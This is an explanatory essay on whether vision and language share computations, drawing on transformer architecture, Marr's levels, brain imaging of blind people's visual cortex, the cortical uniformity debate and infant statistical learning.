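# Shared Computations for Vision and Language in Brains and Neural Networks

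## What it means for vision and language to share a computation

Vision and language are two of the main ways people learn about the world, and neuroscientists have long asked how much of the brain serves both. The same question now applies to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units that pass signals to one another through connections. Training on examples sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. Some networks take only images, some only text, and many take both.

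A person can count the bananas in a photo of a cluttered table or in the list "car, flower, banana, hat, banana". In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave both versions of this task to networks that accept images and text, and found that the networks counted words in a list more accurately than objects in an image.

Counting the bananas in a photo and counting them in a written list of the same items should give the same number, but the early stages of the two tasks have different work to do. The photo arrives as patches of colour, with nothing to mark where an object stops, and one banana may lie half behind another. The list arrives already divided into objects, each under a name that looks nothing like the object itself. Later on, both tasks need some way of telling that an item is a banana and some way of keeping a total, so a shared computation is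 more plausible at those stages.

### Four senses of sharing

Images, text and speech are different *modalities*, or kinds of input. Two modalities have *shared parts* if the same neurons, patch of cortex or network weights process both. They can share parts and still have little else in common, just as a laptop's spell-checker and photo editor do different jobs on the same transistors.

*Shared function* means that vision and language use the same operation, whether or not the same parts perform it. For example, a child and a cash register can both add a column of figures, though they have no parts in common.

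Two systems, or two halves of one system, have a *shared representation* when the same items stand in similar relations to one another in both. Systems can compute the same function without one. A binary adder and a decimal adder give the same sums, but their codes place different numbers close together. In binary, 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in every digit, while 7 and 15 (1111) differ in only one. In decimal, 07 and 08 differ in one digit, while 07 and 15 differ in both. Conversely, a network that names photographs and a network that predicts the next word of a text might both place cats near dogs and far from lorries, but do quite different things with that arrangement.

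The last sense is a *shared learning rule*, meaning one learning procedure applied to different data. Most current networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Two copies of one network trained this way, one on weather maps and the other on chess games, will end up with different weights and different operations. A shared learning rule is therefore not enough to show that two networks share operations.

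### Marr's three levels

These distinctions go back to David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers and argued that any information-processing device needs explanation at three levels. The standard example, from Marr (1982), is the cash register. The top, *computational* level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, because addition is the only operation that fits the rules people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same sum, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers *representation and algorithm*, such as Arabic numerals and adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level, *implementation*, covers the physical parts, such as wheels or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, Marr mentions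 a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using the same unbeatable algorithm as ordinary computer programs.

Shared parts clearly belong at the level of implementation. Shared representation belongs at the middle level, the algorithmic one, though this classification depends somewhat on the method used to study it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places similarity judgements at the algorithmic level and analysis of the geometry of activity across a network's units at the level of implementation, although both methods show which items a system treats as alike.

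Shared function is harder to assign to a level. If "the same operation" means only that two systems give the same answers to the same questions, it belongs to the computational level, and any two systems that count bananas correctly share it. If it means that they follow the same steps, it belongs to the algorithmic level. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to say which they mean, and illustrate the levels with grammar. The claim that a network completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then the subject's number, then the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the number is about implementation.

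Confusion between the levels has caused disputes. For example, earlier analyses of small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, disagreed about whether the networks all learn the same thing, since their circuits differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces the differing circuits to one abstract solution. The paper calls that solution an algorithm but also places it at Marr's computational level, so even a careful treatment does not keep the computational and algorithmic levels separate.

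Marr's scheme has no obvious place for a learning rule. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the levels with Marr, proposed adding learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. The paper includes objections from two colleagues. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm, and doubted that either addition is a "level" in Marr's sense. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism. Nishihara's version is more useful here, because a claim that two systems "learn in the same way" could be about the goal of learning, the procedure, or the changes in cells and weights that carry it out.

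### How a transformer handles words and image patches

Many of the networks that researchers compare across vision and language are *transformers*. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation. A transformer turns its input into a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers, and updates them in successive layers. Each item in the list is a *token*. In text, a token stands for a word or a piece of a word, and the network looks up a learned vector for it.

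In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied nearly the same design to images. Their network cuts a picture into small squares, lists the colour values of each square in a row, and multiplies the row by a learned matrix to get a vector, or token. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. The network adds another learned vector to each token to mark its position, then processes the tokens as a text network processes words. Two of the three model sizes came directly from BERT, a text network.

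Every layer has two steps. The first, *attention*, updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. Then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. The network's *activations* at a given layer are the numbers it holds there while processing an input.

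Attention starts by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. A token's query meets the keys of all the tokens, the quality of each match becomes a weight, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with $d_k$ numbers in each key, the whole step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

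The product of Q and K contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Dividing by the square root keeps the scores in a workable range. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, very large scores would put almost all the weight on one token and leave training with almost no signal for adjusting the others.

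In this example, the query is (2, 0) and each of the three keys has two numbers, so the divisor is √2, or about 1.41. The last two columns give two invented interpretations of the same arithmetic.

| Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Weight | As words | As image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.77 | "bananas" | the other half of the same banana |
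| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | "on" | bare tablecloth |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.19 | "table" | an edge where fruit meets cloth |

In the first reading, the query comes from "are" in the sentence "The bananas on the table are ripe". The verb's form depends on its subject, so "bananas" matches best, and "table", a noun but not the subject, matches a little. In the second reading, the query comes from an image patch that shows one end of a banana, and the patch that shows the rest of the banana matches best. The weights are identical in both readings, but the verb takes in information about its subject, while the patch takes in information about the shape it belongs to.

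The architecture guarantees a common form of matching, but training determines what counts as a match. The learned matrices determine, for example, whether a large first number in a key stands for a plural subject or a curved yellow outline. Finding attention in both an image network and a text network is therefore weak evidence that they share a function. The image transformer had to learn even how patches are arranged, because its position vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it needed a great deal of data. After training on 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, a standard precaution against overfitting, it scored a few percentage points below conventional image networks of similar size. With 14 million images, it still trailed the best conventional networks by about three points on ImageNet, a standard recognition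 test. Its largest version matched or beat them only when trained on about 300 million images.

Real transformers run several attention operations in parallel in each layer, eight in the original design, each with its own matrices. One of these *heads* can link verbs to subjects while another does something unrelated. This matters for vision-language models, which usually join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into tokens, an adapter often converts them to the format of word tokens, and the language model processes the combined list. Both modalities can use all of the language model's weights, but they need not rely on the same ones. Nikankin and colleagues found that they mostly do not on the counting task and others like it.

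### Linear maps and rotations

Researchers compare two networks by the relations between their vectors rather than number by number, because nothing makes the first number in one network's vectors correspond to the first number in another's. For example, a quarter turn changes the three keys in the example from (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) to (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). Every vector changes, but every length and every angle between vectors stays the same. If the query gets the same turn, the attention weights also stay the same. A *rotation* in this sense is a conversion that keeps all lengths and angles, and two sets of vectors that differ only by a rotation are the same representation in different coordinates.

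A *linear map* is any conversion by multiplication with a matrix. Besides rotating vectors, it can stretch some directions and flatten others. For example, tripling the second number in each key widens the angle between the first and third keys from 45 degrees to about 72, so the third key points much closer to the direction of the second. If a rotation converts one system's vectors into another's, the items have the same relations to one another in both systems. If the conversion requires a more general linear map, the second system's information is still easy to read from the first, but an item's nearest neighbours may differ between the two. A linear map with many adjustable numbers can fit almost anything when there are few examples, so it has to be tested on items that weren't used to fit it.

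*Representational alignment* is a measured degree of shared representation. The claim that separately trained vision and language models converge is based on measures of this alignment.

### Two brain systems and the scanner

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, at the back of the head. From there the *ventral visual pathway* runs forward along the underside of the brain, through areas that process the form and identity of objects. In the usual account, given in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in the first area, V1, respond to edges at particular angles, neurons in V4 to the curvature of outlines, and neurons in the inferotemporal cortex to more complex shapes. Almost everyone also has patches further along that respond most to faces, to places or to written words, as *Individual variation in the functional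 lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* calls the pathway's hierarchy of stages disputed beyond the earliest areas.

The *language network* is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Researchers locate it in each person by subtracting one brain response from another. In *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026), 772 people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, one item at a time. Both are print, so subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences removes most of the activity due to seeing letters and leaves the activity due to words, grammar and meaning. Even with 17 additional areas outside the familiar core, the language-selective tissue made up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

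*Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* reports that reading and listening draw on largely the same brain areas within one person. These areas are therefore shared between vision and hearing, though the input is language in both cases. The language network responds little or not at all to arithmetic, music or logic. According to *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, its relation to meaning without words, as in a film or a photograph, is still debated.

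Most of this evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or *fMRI*, which records changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. It produces one signal for each *voxel*, a small block of tissue. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* states that a voxel of about a cubic millimetre contains one to two million neurons and other cells. Even a tenth as many could easily include one population of neurons that responds to pictures and another that responds to words, and the scanner would show the voxel as active for both.

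The signal is also slow. It peaks four to five seconds after the neural event, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and participants in Wolna and colleagues' reading task see about ten words in that time. Its link to brain activity is looser than many studies assume. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen use directly, along with the usual signal, in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved the opposite way. Oxygen use rose on average across the voxels where the signal rose, but showed no reliable change across those where it fell, so a reported "deactivation" deserves more suspicion than a reported activation.

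### What each kind of evidence can show

*Similarity* is the easiest evidence of a shared computation to collect, but also the weakest. Two regions may respond to the same items, or two networks may arrange the same items alike. This bears on whether they share a representation, but a third factor can also produce the similarity. If the banana pictures in an experiment are all bright and the banana sentences all short, two systems may separate bananas from cars in the same way, one by brightness and the other by sentence length. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* classes the overwhelming majority of findings that link brain activity to mental states as correlates of this kind, and Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from the behaviour of neurons.

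A further test is *transfer*, in which researchers fit a model on one modality and test it on the other. They might train a decoder, a program that guesses what a person is seeing from the brain response, and then test it on responses to sentences. Or they might keep the layers of a text network *frozen*, at their trained values, and feed them images. Success shows that the format learned from one modality is usable for the other. The main confound is that experimenters usually add a trainable piece, such as a linear map at the input or a classifier at the output, which may produce the success by itself. Running the same test on a network with random weights gives some idea of how much the added piece contributes. A decoder can also read out information that the brain never uses.

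Brain damage gives evidence about causes. If a stroke removes an ability, the lost tissue contributed to it. The evidence is clearer when one ability is lost and another remains. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, can keep other cognitive abilities intact, so those abilities do not depend on the lost tissue. The loss of both is harder to interpret, because natural lesions are often large and can destroy two neighbouring systems at once. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* lists further problems: an injury can disturb distant regions, surviving circuits can take over, and several circuits may be able to do the same job. If a patient recovers, it may therefore be unclear whether the damaged region was ever necessary.

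An *intervention* deliberately changes an activation to see whether the output changes. In an artificial network, the experimenter can choose exactly where to intervene and can add information as well as remove it, whereas a stroke only removes it. Suppose a vision-language model processes a written list with five bananas, and the experimenter records its activations at one layer. The model then processes a photo with two bananas, and the experimenter overwrites the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from two to five, the later layers have used the count from the text in place of the count from the image. This is direct evidence that the two counts have compatible representations and that later operations work on either one. It doesn't show whether the earlier layers computed the two counts in the same way.

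The main confound is that overwriting activations may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Its behaviour in that state is weak evidence of how it normally works, so a good experiment also tries random replacements of the same size. A null result is ambiguous because a second route through the network may carry the same information. In people, the nearest equivalent is brief magnetic or electrical stimulation of the brain, which is far less precise.

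None of these methods tests directly for a shared learning rule. Engineers can look up the rule they chose for an artificial network, but evidence about the brain's rule has to come from tracking its responses while someone learns.

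## Visual cortex that reads words and processes speech

In people born blind, the areas at the back of the brain that would normally process images receive no useful signals from the eyes. Many of these areas respond instead to speech and to Braille read by touch. The same tissue therefore seems to serve vision in some people and language in others. This could mean that vision and language need similar operations. Alternatively, the tissue may do something much simpler than language, or only receive the results of work in other areas.

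### Spoken sentences

The visual areas lie in the *occipital cortex*, at the back of the brain. Early studies of how this region responds to language mostly compared complex language tasks with simpler control tasks, so the response might have come from effort or memory load. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, made the control tasks harder than the language tasks.

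In their first experiment, ten blind and 22 sighted people listened to short passages and answered true-or-false questions about them. For the control, they listened to speech played backwards and matched snippets of sound. They got 82% of the questions right but only 54% of the control items, so a region that responds only to task difficulty should respond more to the backward speech.

In the second experiment, 11 blind and 17 sighted people listened to five kinds of seven-second recordings. After each recording, they judged whether a short probe, such as a single word, came from it. One kind, "jabberwocky" sentences, had normal grammar but used nonsense words such as "florp" in place of every noun, verb and adjective.

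| Recording | Real content words | Sentence structure | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes | 82% |
| Jabberwocky | no | yes | 80% |
| Word lists | yes | no | 80% |
| Nonword lists | no | no | 72% |
| Backward speech | no | no | 76% |

In both experiments, activity in the cortex around left V1 differed more between sentences and backward speech in blind people than in sighted people. In the blind group, three left occipital regions also responded more to recordings with sentence structure than to those without it, and more to real words than to nonwords. Sighted people's language areas showed the same two effects. Unlike those areas, the occipital regions also responded slightly more to nonwords than to backward speech. A right occipital region that responded to sound showed no reliable difference among the five conditions.

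The measurements for each of the three left regions come from only seven or eight blind people. The effect of structure also combines ordinary sentences with jabberwocky, so it doesn't show how much grammar adds when the words mean nothing. Bedny and colleagues caution that occipital cortex may not perform every language computation, and may not perform them the way the language areas do.

The visual cortex of people born blind seems to respond to grammar. Lane, Kanjlia and colleagues (2015), in *"Visual" Cortex of Congenitally Blind Adults Responds to Syntactic Movement*, found a response to sentences in which a phrase is separated from the verb that gives it its role. In "the cake that the children ate", for example, the listener has to link "cake" to "ate". Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, add that blind people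 with stronger occipital responses do better on tests of syntax.

The review also describes a result that makes the effort explanation plausible again. When blind participants did easy and hard versions of several tasks, the hard versions produced more activity across much of both sides of the occipital cortex, and the voxels most sensitive to difficulty in one task were also sensitive to it in the others. Effort cannot explain why the left occipital cortex responded more to sentences, the easiest material, than to backward speech. Difficulty and language could both affect the same voxel by driving different neurons within it.

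The visual cortex's response to language depends heavily on the age at which a person loses sight, and most of the change seems to happen in childhood. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, found that left occipital areas responded more to sentences than to backward speech only in people blind from birth, not in those who went blind later. Other studies in the review by Xiao and colleagues found weaker or less differentiated responses in people who went blind as adults.

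### Grammar or the things that words describe

A sentence contains more grammar than a list of words, but it also describes more of the physical world, so a response that grows with linguistic complexity could reflect either the grammar or the physical content. Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*. Twenty blind and 20 sighted Polish speakers heard singular nouns and verbs and silently put them into the plural. Some words were concrete, like "cup" and "kick", some were abstract, like "fairness" and "think", and others were invented, with proper Polish endings.

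The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish blocks of nouns from blocks of verbs using the pattern of activity in a brain area, and tested it on scanning runs with different words. They also varied the word endings and spoken cues between runs so that the classifier could not rely on sounds. If an area encodes the grammatical difference between nouns and verbs, the classifier should succeed with all three kinds of word, since listeners could recognise even the invented ones as nouns or verbs.

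Among the visual areas, only V5/MT, which responds to motion, passed the overall test in blind people, with an accuracy of 54.3% against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 55.9% for concrete words and no better than chance for abstract or invented ones. In the superior temporal cortex, a classic language region, the classifier did about equally well with all three kinds. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that V5/MT encodes the motion a word suggests, which is greater for "kick" than for "cup". On their account, language areas process a word's meaning and then send information about the physical properties it implies back to the visual areas that normally handle them, with motion going to V5/MT and shape to the ventral pathway.

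The effect is small, and it appeared in 14 of the 20 blind participants. A second analysis, which swept a small window across the whole brain, did not confirm it, perhaps because the window covered only one hemisphere at a time. The statistics also did not clearly show that the advantage for concrete words was specific to blind people. After outliers were removed, sighted people showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This fits the proposed explanation, which assumes that the feedback route exists in everyone and is easier to detect without competing signals from the eyes.

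The study used single words, so it has little bearing on the results for sentences. An explanation based on what words refer to would not easily account for responses to jabberwocky, whose content words refer to nothing. If jabberwocky alone reliably produced a stronger response in occipital cortex than lists of nonwords, that would be strong evidence of some sensitivity to grammar.

Connections between visual and frontal cortex also support the feedback account. Bedny and colleagues found that, at rest, a left occipital region was more closely coupled with frontal language areas, but less closely coupled with auditory cortex, in blind people than in sighted people. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* reports stronger coupling between five visual areas and Broca's area, a frontal language area.

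Feedback from the frontal lobe probably explains only part of this response, however. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* reports that activity around V1 in early blind people follows the timing of intelligible speech. Frontal language areas in sighted people do not follow the rhythm of syllables this way, so they are an unlikely source of that timing. The paper suggests that some of the signal arrives through existing pathways between hearing and vision, which would make part of the response sensory rather than linguistic.

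### Does the task need this cortex?

Brain scans cannot show whether occipital activity helps a blind person read or understand anything. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation* gives some evidence. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, which makes neurons fire and briefly disrupts their activity. If performance suffers, that activity probably contributed to it. *Transcranial brain stimulation* describes the classic case, in which pulses over visual areas disrupted Braille reading in blind people but did not affect sighted people reading raised Roman letters by touch.

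Evidence from stroke is consistent with this. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who completely lost that ability after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. It also lists studies in which stimulation made early blind people worse at remembering words and locating sounds. The occipital cortex could contribute to Braille reading and sound location through spatial processing rather than language. Results from verb generation, in which a person hears a noun and produces a fitting verb, are more telling. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that when the occipital pole was stimulated during this task, blind people made mainly errors of meaning. It also reports that fine differences in word meaning were only weakly decodable from early visual cortex, and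 describes this cortex's role in meaning as unsettled.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt the stimulation studies in *Against cortical reorganisation*. In the classic Braille experiment, pulses over visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex only assists with touch. Repeated pulses also spread along connections to other areas, so a coil over the occipital cortex may impair language by disturbing the frontal lobe. This is a serious concern in blind people because their occipital and frontal areas are more strongly coupled.

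Visual cortex can also be active during a task without contributing to it. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied a person with very poor sight who reads both magnified print and Braille. Parts of the person's visual cortex responded to Braille characters, but stimulation showed that these areas did not contribute to telling the characters apart.

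The effects of stimulation can appear within days. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes sighted people who wore a blindfold for five days while learning to tell Braille characters apart. By the fifth day, occipital stimulation impaired their performance. A day after they took the blindfold off, it no longer did, although they had kept the skill. Long-distance connections are unlikely to grow in five days and disappear in one, so signals from touch probably already reached visual cortex and became stronger in the dark. The study tested only touch, so it does not show that adults can recruit visual cortex for language this quickly.

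### The visual word form area

The *visual word form area* is the patch of the ventral pathway in the left hemisphere that responds most to written words. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so evolution cannot have produced a region for it. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the *neuronal recycling* hypothesis, in which learning to read takes over cortex that evolved for a related purpose, such as recognising objects, and has to work within its limits. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) places this among several theories in which old circuits acquire new uses, and notes that Dehaene's version concerns development within a lifetime, whereas Anderson's concerns evolution.

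To become a reading area, the patch needs some ability to process the shapes of letters, and connections to the areas that process language. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* bears on the first requirement. Nine sighted adults who had learned to read Braille by touch judged whether strings of Braille were real words. They became less accurate when the experimenters stimulated the visual word form area, so the area contributed to reading even without print. But all nine could already read print, and might have pictured the letters under their fingers.

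People born blind cannot do this, and in them the area may have a different job. Xiao and colleagues report evidence that it supports higher-level speech processing, such as processing the sounds or meanings of words, whereas in sighted people it processes their visual form. *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* suggests that the region may join the language network before a blind child learns Braille, and that its later activity during Braille reading may reflect language in general as well as spelling. On this view, its connections are much the same as in sighted people, and only the information arriving through them differs. The region can then perform a different operation in the two groups despite having the same location and similar connections.

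If connections guide where reading develops, they should exist before a child can read. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of newborns whose secondary visual cortex was more strongly coupled with the frontal lobe than with areas for hearing, touch and movement. In this respect, the newborns resembled blind adults more than sighted ones. Links between visual and frontal cortex evidently precede literacy, and sight seems to weaken them relative to other links, rather than blindness creating them. This is only indirect evidence about reading, because the finding concerns secondary visual cortex in general and not the future word form area. Coupling measured in a scanner also doesn't show that nerve fibres directly connect two areas.

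### The case for one cortical algorithm

Some people go much further and conclude from evidence like this that the whole neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, carries out a single basic operation, as the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the modern case. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, another LessWrong post, calls the idea the "common cortical algorithm". On this view, tissue that receives visual information does vision, and the same tissue would control movement if it were connected to motor pathways. Byrnes allows for local differences in settings, such as the density of certain neurons, and for a rough wiring plan in the genes.

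The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cortex has much the same anatomy everywhere.
2. Auditory cortex that receives visual input develops into something like visual cortex.
3. After blindness, visual cortex takes on touch, hearing and language.
4. The simplest explanation is that all cortex follows one general procedure, and that its inputs determine what it ends up doing.

**Anatomy.** Even critics accept much of the first premise. Marcus (2014), in *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk on joint work with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, concedes that Broca's area and visual cortex look surprisingly alike. Marcus also cites a study of rodents in which the types of cell in a piece of cortex predicted about 75% of the pattern of connections between them. But researchers keep finding differences when they look more closely. The brain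 may have 700 or 800 types of neuron, and it has hundreds of different proteins at the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals. Nobody knows how many of these differences affect computation. Similar anatomy is weak evidence of shared computation in any case, just as two transformers can both use attention and still compute different things.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery on newborn ferrets that the second premise rests on. Surgeons damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives signals from the eyes, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed their signals to auditory cortex.

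According to Makin and Krakauer's review, the ferrets' auditory cortex then developed patches of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, like those in V1, and its internal connections came to resemble V1's. In a later experiment, ferrets that depended on the rewired pathway could still tell light from sound. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped detecting light on that pathway but still detected sound. This is much stronger evidence of a causal role than any available for blind people.

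But the ferrets only had to detect a light, so the task did not test whether they used the new cells to judge the angle of a line. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that their vision was also degraded and that they were less able to discriminate. Auditory cortex was a favourable place to try because, like V1, it receives input from the thalamus in its fourth layer, amplifies it through loops of excitation and shapes it with inhibition. The original investigators suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar stereotyped operations on whatever they receive. That supports a shared function, but only between vision and hearing. The uniformity argument requires that prefrontal cortex would have responded to input from the eyes in the same way, and Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether it would.

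**Takeover after blindness.** Makin and Krakauer call a change reorganisation only if the area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and thereby contributes to behaviour. They argue that the evidence from blindness has not met this standard. In blind people, responses to sound and touch occur mostly in higher visual areas, which may respond to several senses in sighted people too. In V1, the loss of vision could reduce inhibition and so amplify weak signals that were always there. Urbaniak and colleagues mention a study that fits this explanation. In it, spoken words activated parts of sighted people's early visual cortex when the task drew attention to meaning.

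The LessWrong post on uniformity also cites a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five and went on to graduate from college. This too has a less dramatic explanation. Language normally activates matching areas in the right hemisphere, though more weakly, so that hemisphere already had some capacity for it. Many children who have strokes around birth live with lasting disabilities that a fully general cortex should have been able to prevent.

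Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a reasonable test for reorganisation in the strict sense. They reply that amplified old inputs do not seem enough to explain why parts of occipital cortex respond selectively to particular cognitive tasks. This is a fair point about sentence structure, which V1 is not normally thought to process. But it shows only that something remains unexplained. Visual cortex could respond to grammar without analysing it if feedback delivered a signal that already reflected sentence structure.

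Even if the first three premises were secure, cortex might not run one general procedure. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares cortex to stem cells, which start out alike and then follow one of several built-in programs depending on their location. Cortex might likewise contain one program for visual data and another for sound, and select between them according to its input. The rewired ferret experiments don't distinguish the two theories, since both predict that auditory cortex receiving visual input would start to act like visual cortex. The post favours a general algorithm mainly because training by gradient descent has succeeded at classifying images, producing speech and playing Go, so general learning procedures evidently exist.

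Marcus prefers a third possibility, that cortex consists of many reconfigurable blocks. Each block can perform several operations, and its internal configuration, long-range connections and input determine which. The blocks may have evolved as copies of an ancestral circuit that gradually diverged, which would explain why they are broadly similar but differ in many small ways. Marcus adds that researchers have searched for the supposed universal circuit for decades without agreeing on a description of it.

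Marcus's other main objection is about rules. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones. Their last digit is always 0, so the network learns to output 0 for that digit every time and gets every odd number wrong. A person would see at once that the task is to copy the number. Marcus took this as a sign that layered pattern recognisers could not account for language, and said in 2014 that they were still nowhere near understanding it. Language models have since shown that learned networks can handle language, but the example still shows that a learning procedure may fail to find a rule that seems obvious to people.

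Marcus, Marblestone and Dean also listed ten computations that they thought cortex performs, including working memory, decision making and *variable binding*, which ties a placeholder such as "subject" to a particular word. Byrnes proposed a single scheme to explain all ten, in which cortex learns small predictive models and combines them. To understand "you jump", for example, it would combine models for "you", "jump", nouns, verbs and their usual order. Working memory would be the slow fading of recently active models. Some of the explanations are little more than sketches, and the one for decision making assigns reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex. Byrnes has since added a notice that the post contains "mistakes and confusions" and remains online only for historical interest. The post is useful as a clear statement of the view but is weak evidence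 for it.

Marcus treats the single circuit and the single learning rule as largely the same idea, but they have different consequences. Byrnes's version is about a learning algorithm, so even if it were correct, vision and language areas could still end up performing entirely different operations. One model study, *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals*, attributes the language responses to Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Such a general rule could explain how visual cortex comes to respond to words without implying that it processes words as it would have processed images.

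### Reuse without a universal algorithm

Anderson's theory explains how vision and language could share operations even if cortex is far from uniform. Under this theory, a small circuit has a fixed low-level "working", which the brain puts to many high-level "uses". As an invented example, a circuit that tracks the order of events might help with both a dance step and a sentence.

Anderson reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments in 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics, and found that a typical cortical region was active in nine of the domains. Language also used more widely scattered regions than vision did, which Anderson takes as evidence that brain tissue is not all-purpose. Long connections use more resources than short ones, so if any circuit could do any job, the brain should keep the circuits for each job close together. The use of distant regions for language suggests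 that each can do something its neighbours cannot.

This argument is plausible, but counting the regions that both tasks activate doesn't identify the computation they supposedly share. V5/MT is one of the few regions with a specific candidate, the processing of movement. If it processes movement both when a sighted person watches a kick and when a blind person hears the word "kick", then vision and language share a function there, though a modest one that concerns motion, not grammar. With an accuracy of 55.9%, this is a promising hypothesis at best.

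Blind people's visual cortex gives much better support for shared parts, although the sharing is mostly between people. The same patch serves vision in one person and responds to language in another, who never used it to see. The visual word form area of sighted Braille readers is a stronger case because it serves print and touch within one person, but both are forms of reading. None of these experiments tested for a shared representation by comparing how the same items relate to one another in sight and in speech. Urbaniak and colleagues could not make even the related comparison among words, because their design used different words in every run. The results are compatible with a shared learning rule, but also with several different rules that respond to experience in similar ways.

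## Learning rules and solving patterns with and without language

Learning experiments can test for a shared learning rule more directly than brain scans of blind people. An experimenter can put the same pattern into a stream of syllables and a series of shapes, then test whether people learn both and whether those who learn one well also learn the other well. Most of this work concerns *statistical learning*, or picking up how often things occur together without being told to.

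### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who knows no words needs another way to tell where each word ends. One clue is that syllables follow each other more reliably within a word than across a boundary. In "pretty baby", for example, "ty" is more likely to follow "pre" than "ba" is to follow "ty". *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) tested whether infants can find words from this clue alone.

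They invented four words, "bidaku", "padoti", "golabu" and "tupiro". A speech synthesiser then produced 180 words in random order over two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses. The *transitional probability* from a syllable X to a syllable Y is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{\text{number of times } XY \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } X \text{ occurs}}$$

Each of the four words occurs about 45 times, so "bi" does too. "Da" always follows "bi", so the probability of "da" after "bi" is 45/45, or 1.0. "Ku" also occurs about 45 times, but any of the other three words can come next, since no word follows itself. "Pa" follows "ku" only about 15 times, so its probability after "ku" is 15/45, or about 0.33. This drop from 1.0 to 0.33 was the only sign of a word boundary.

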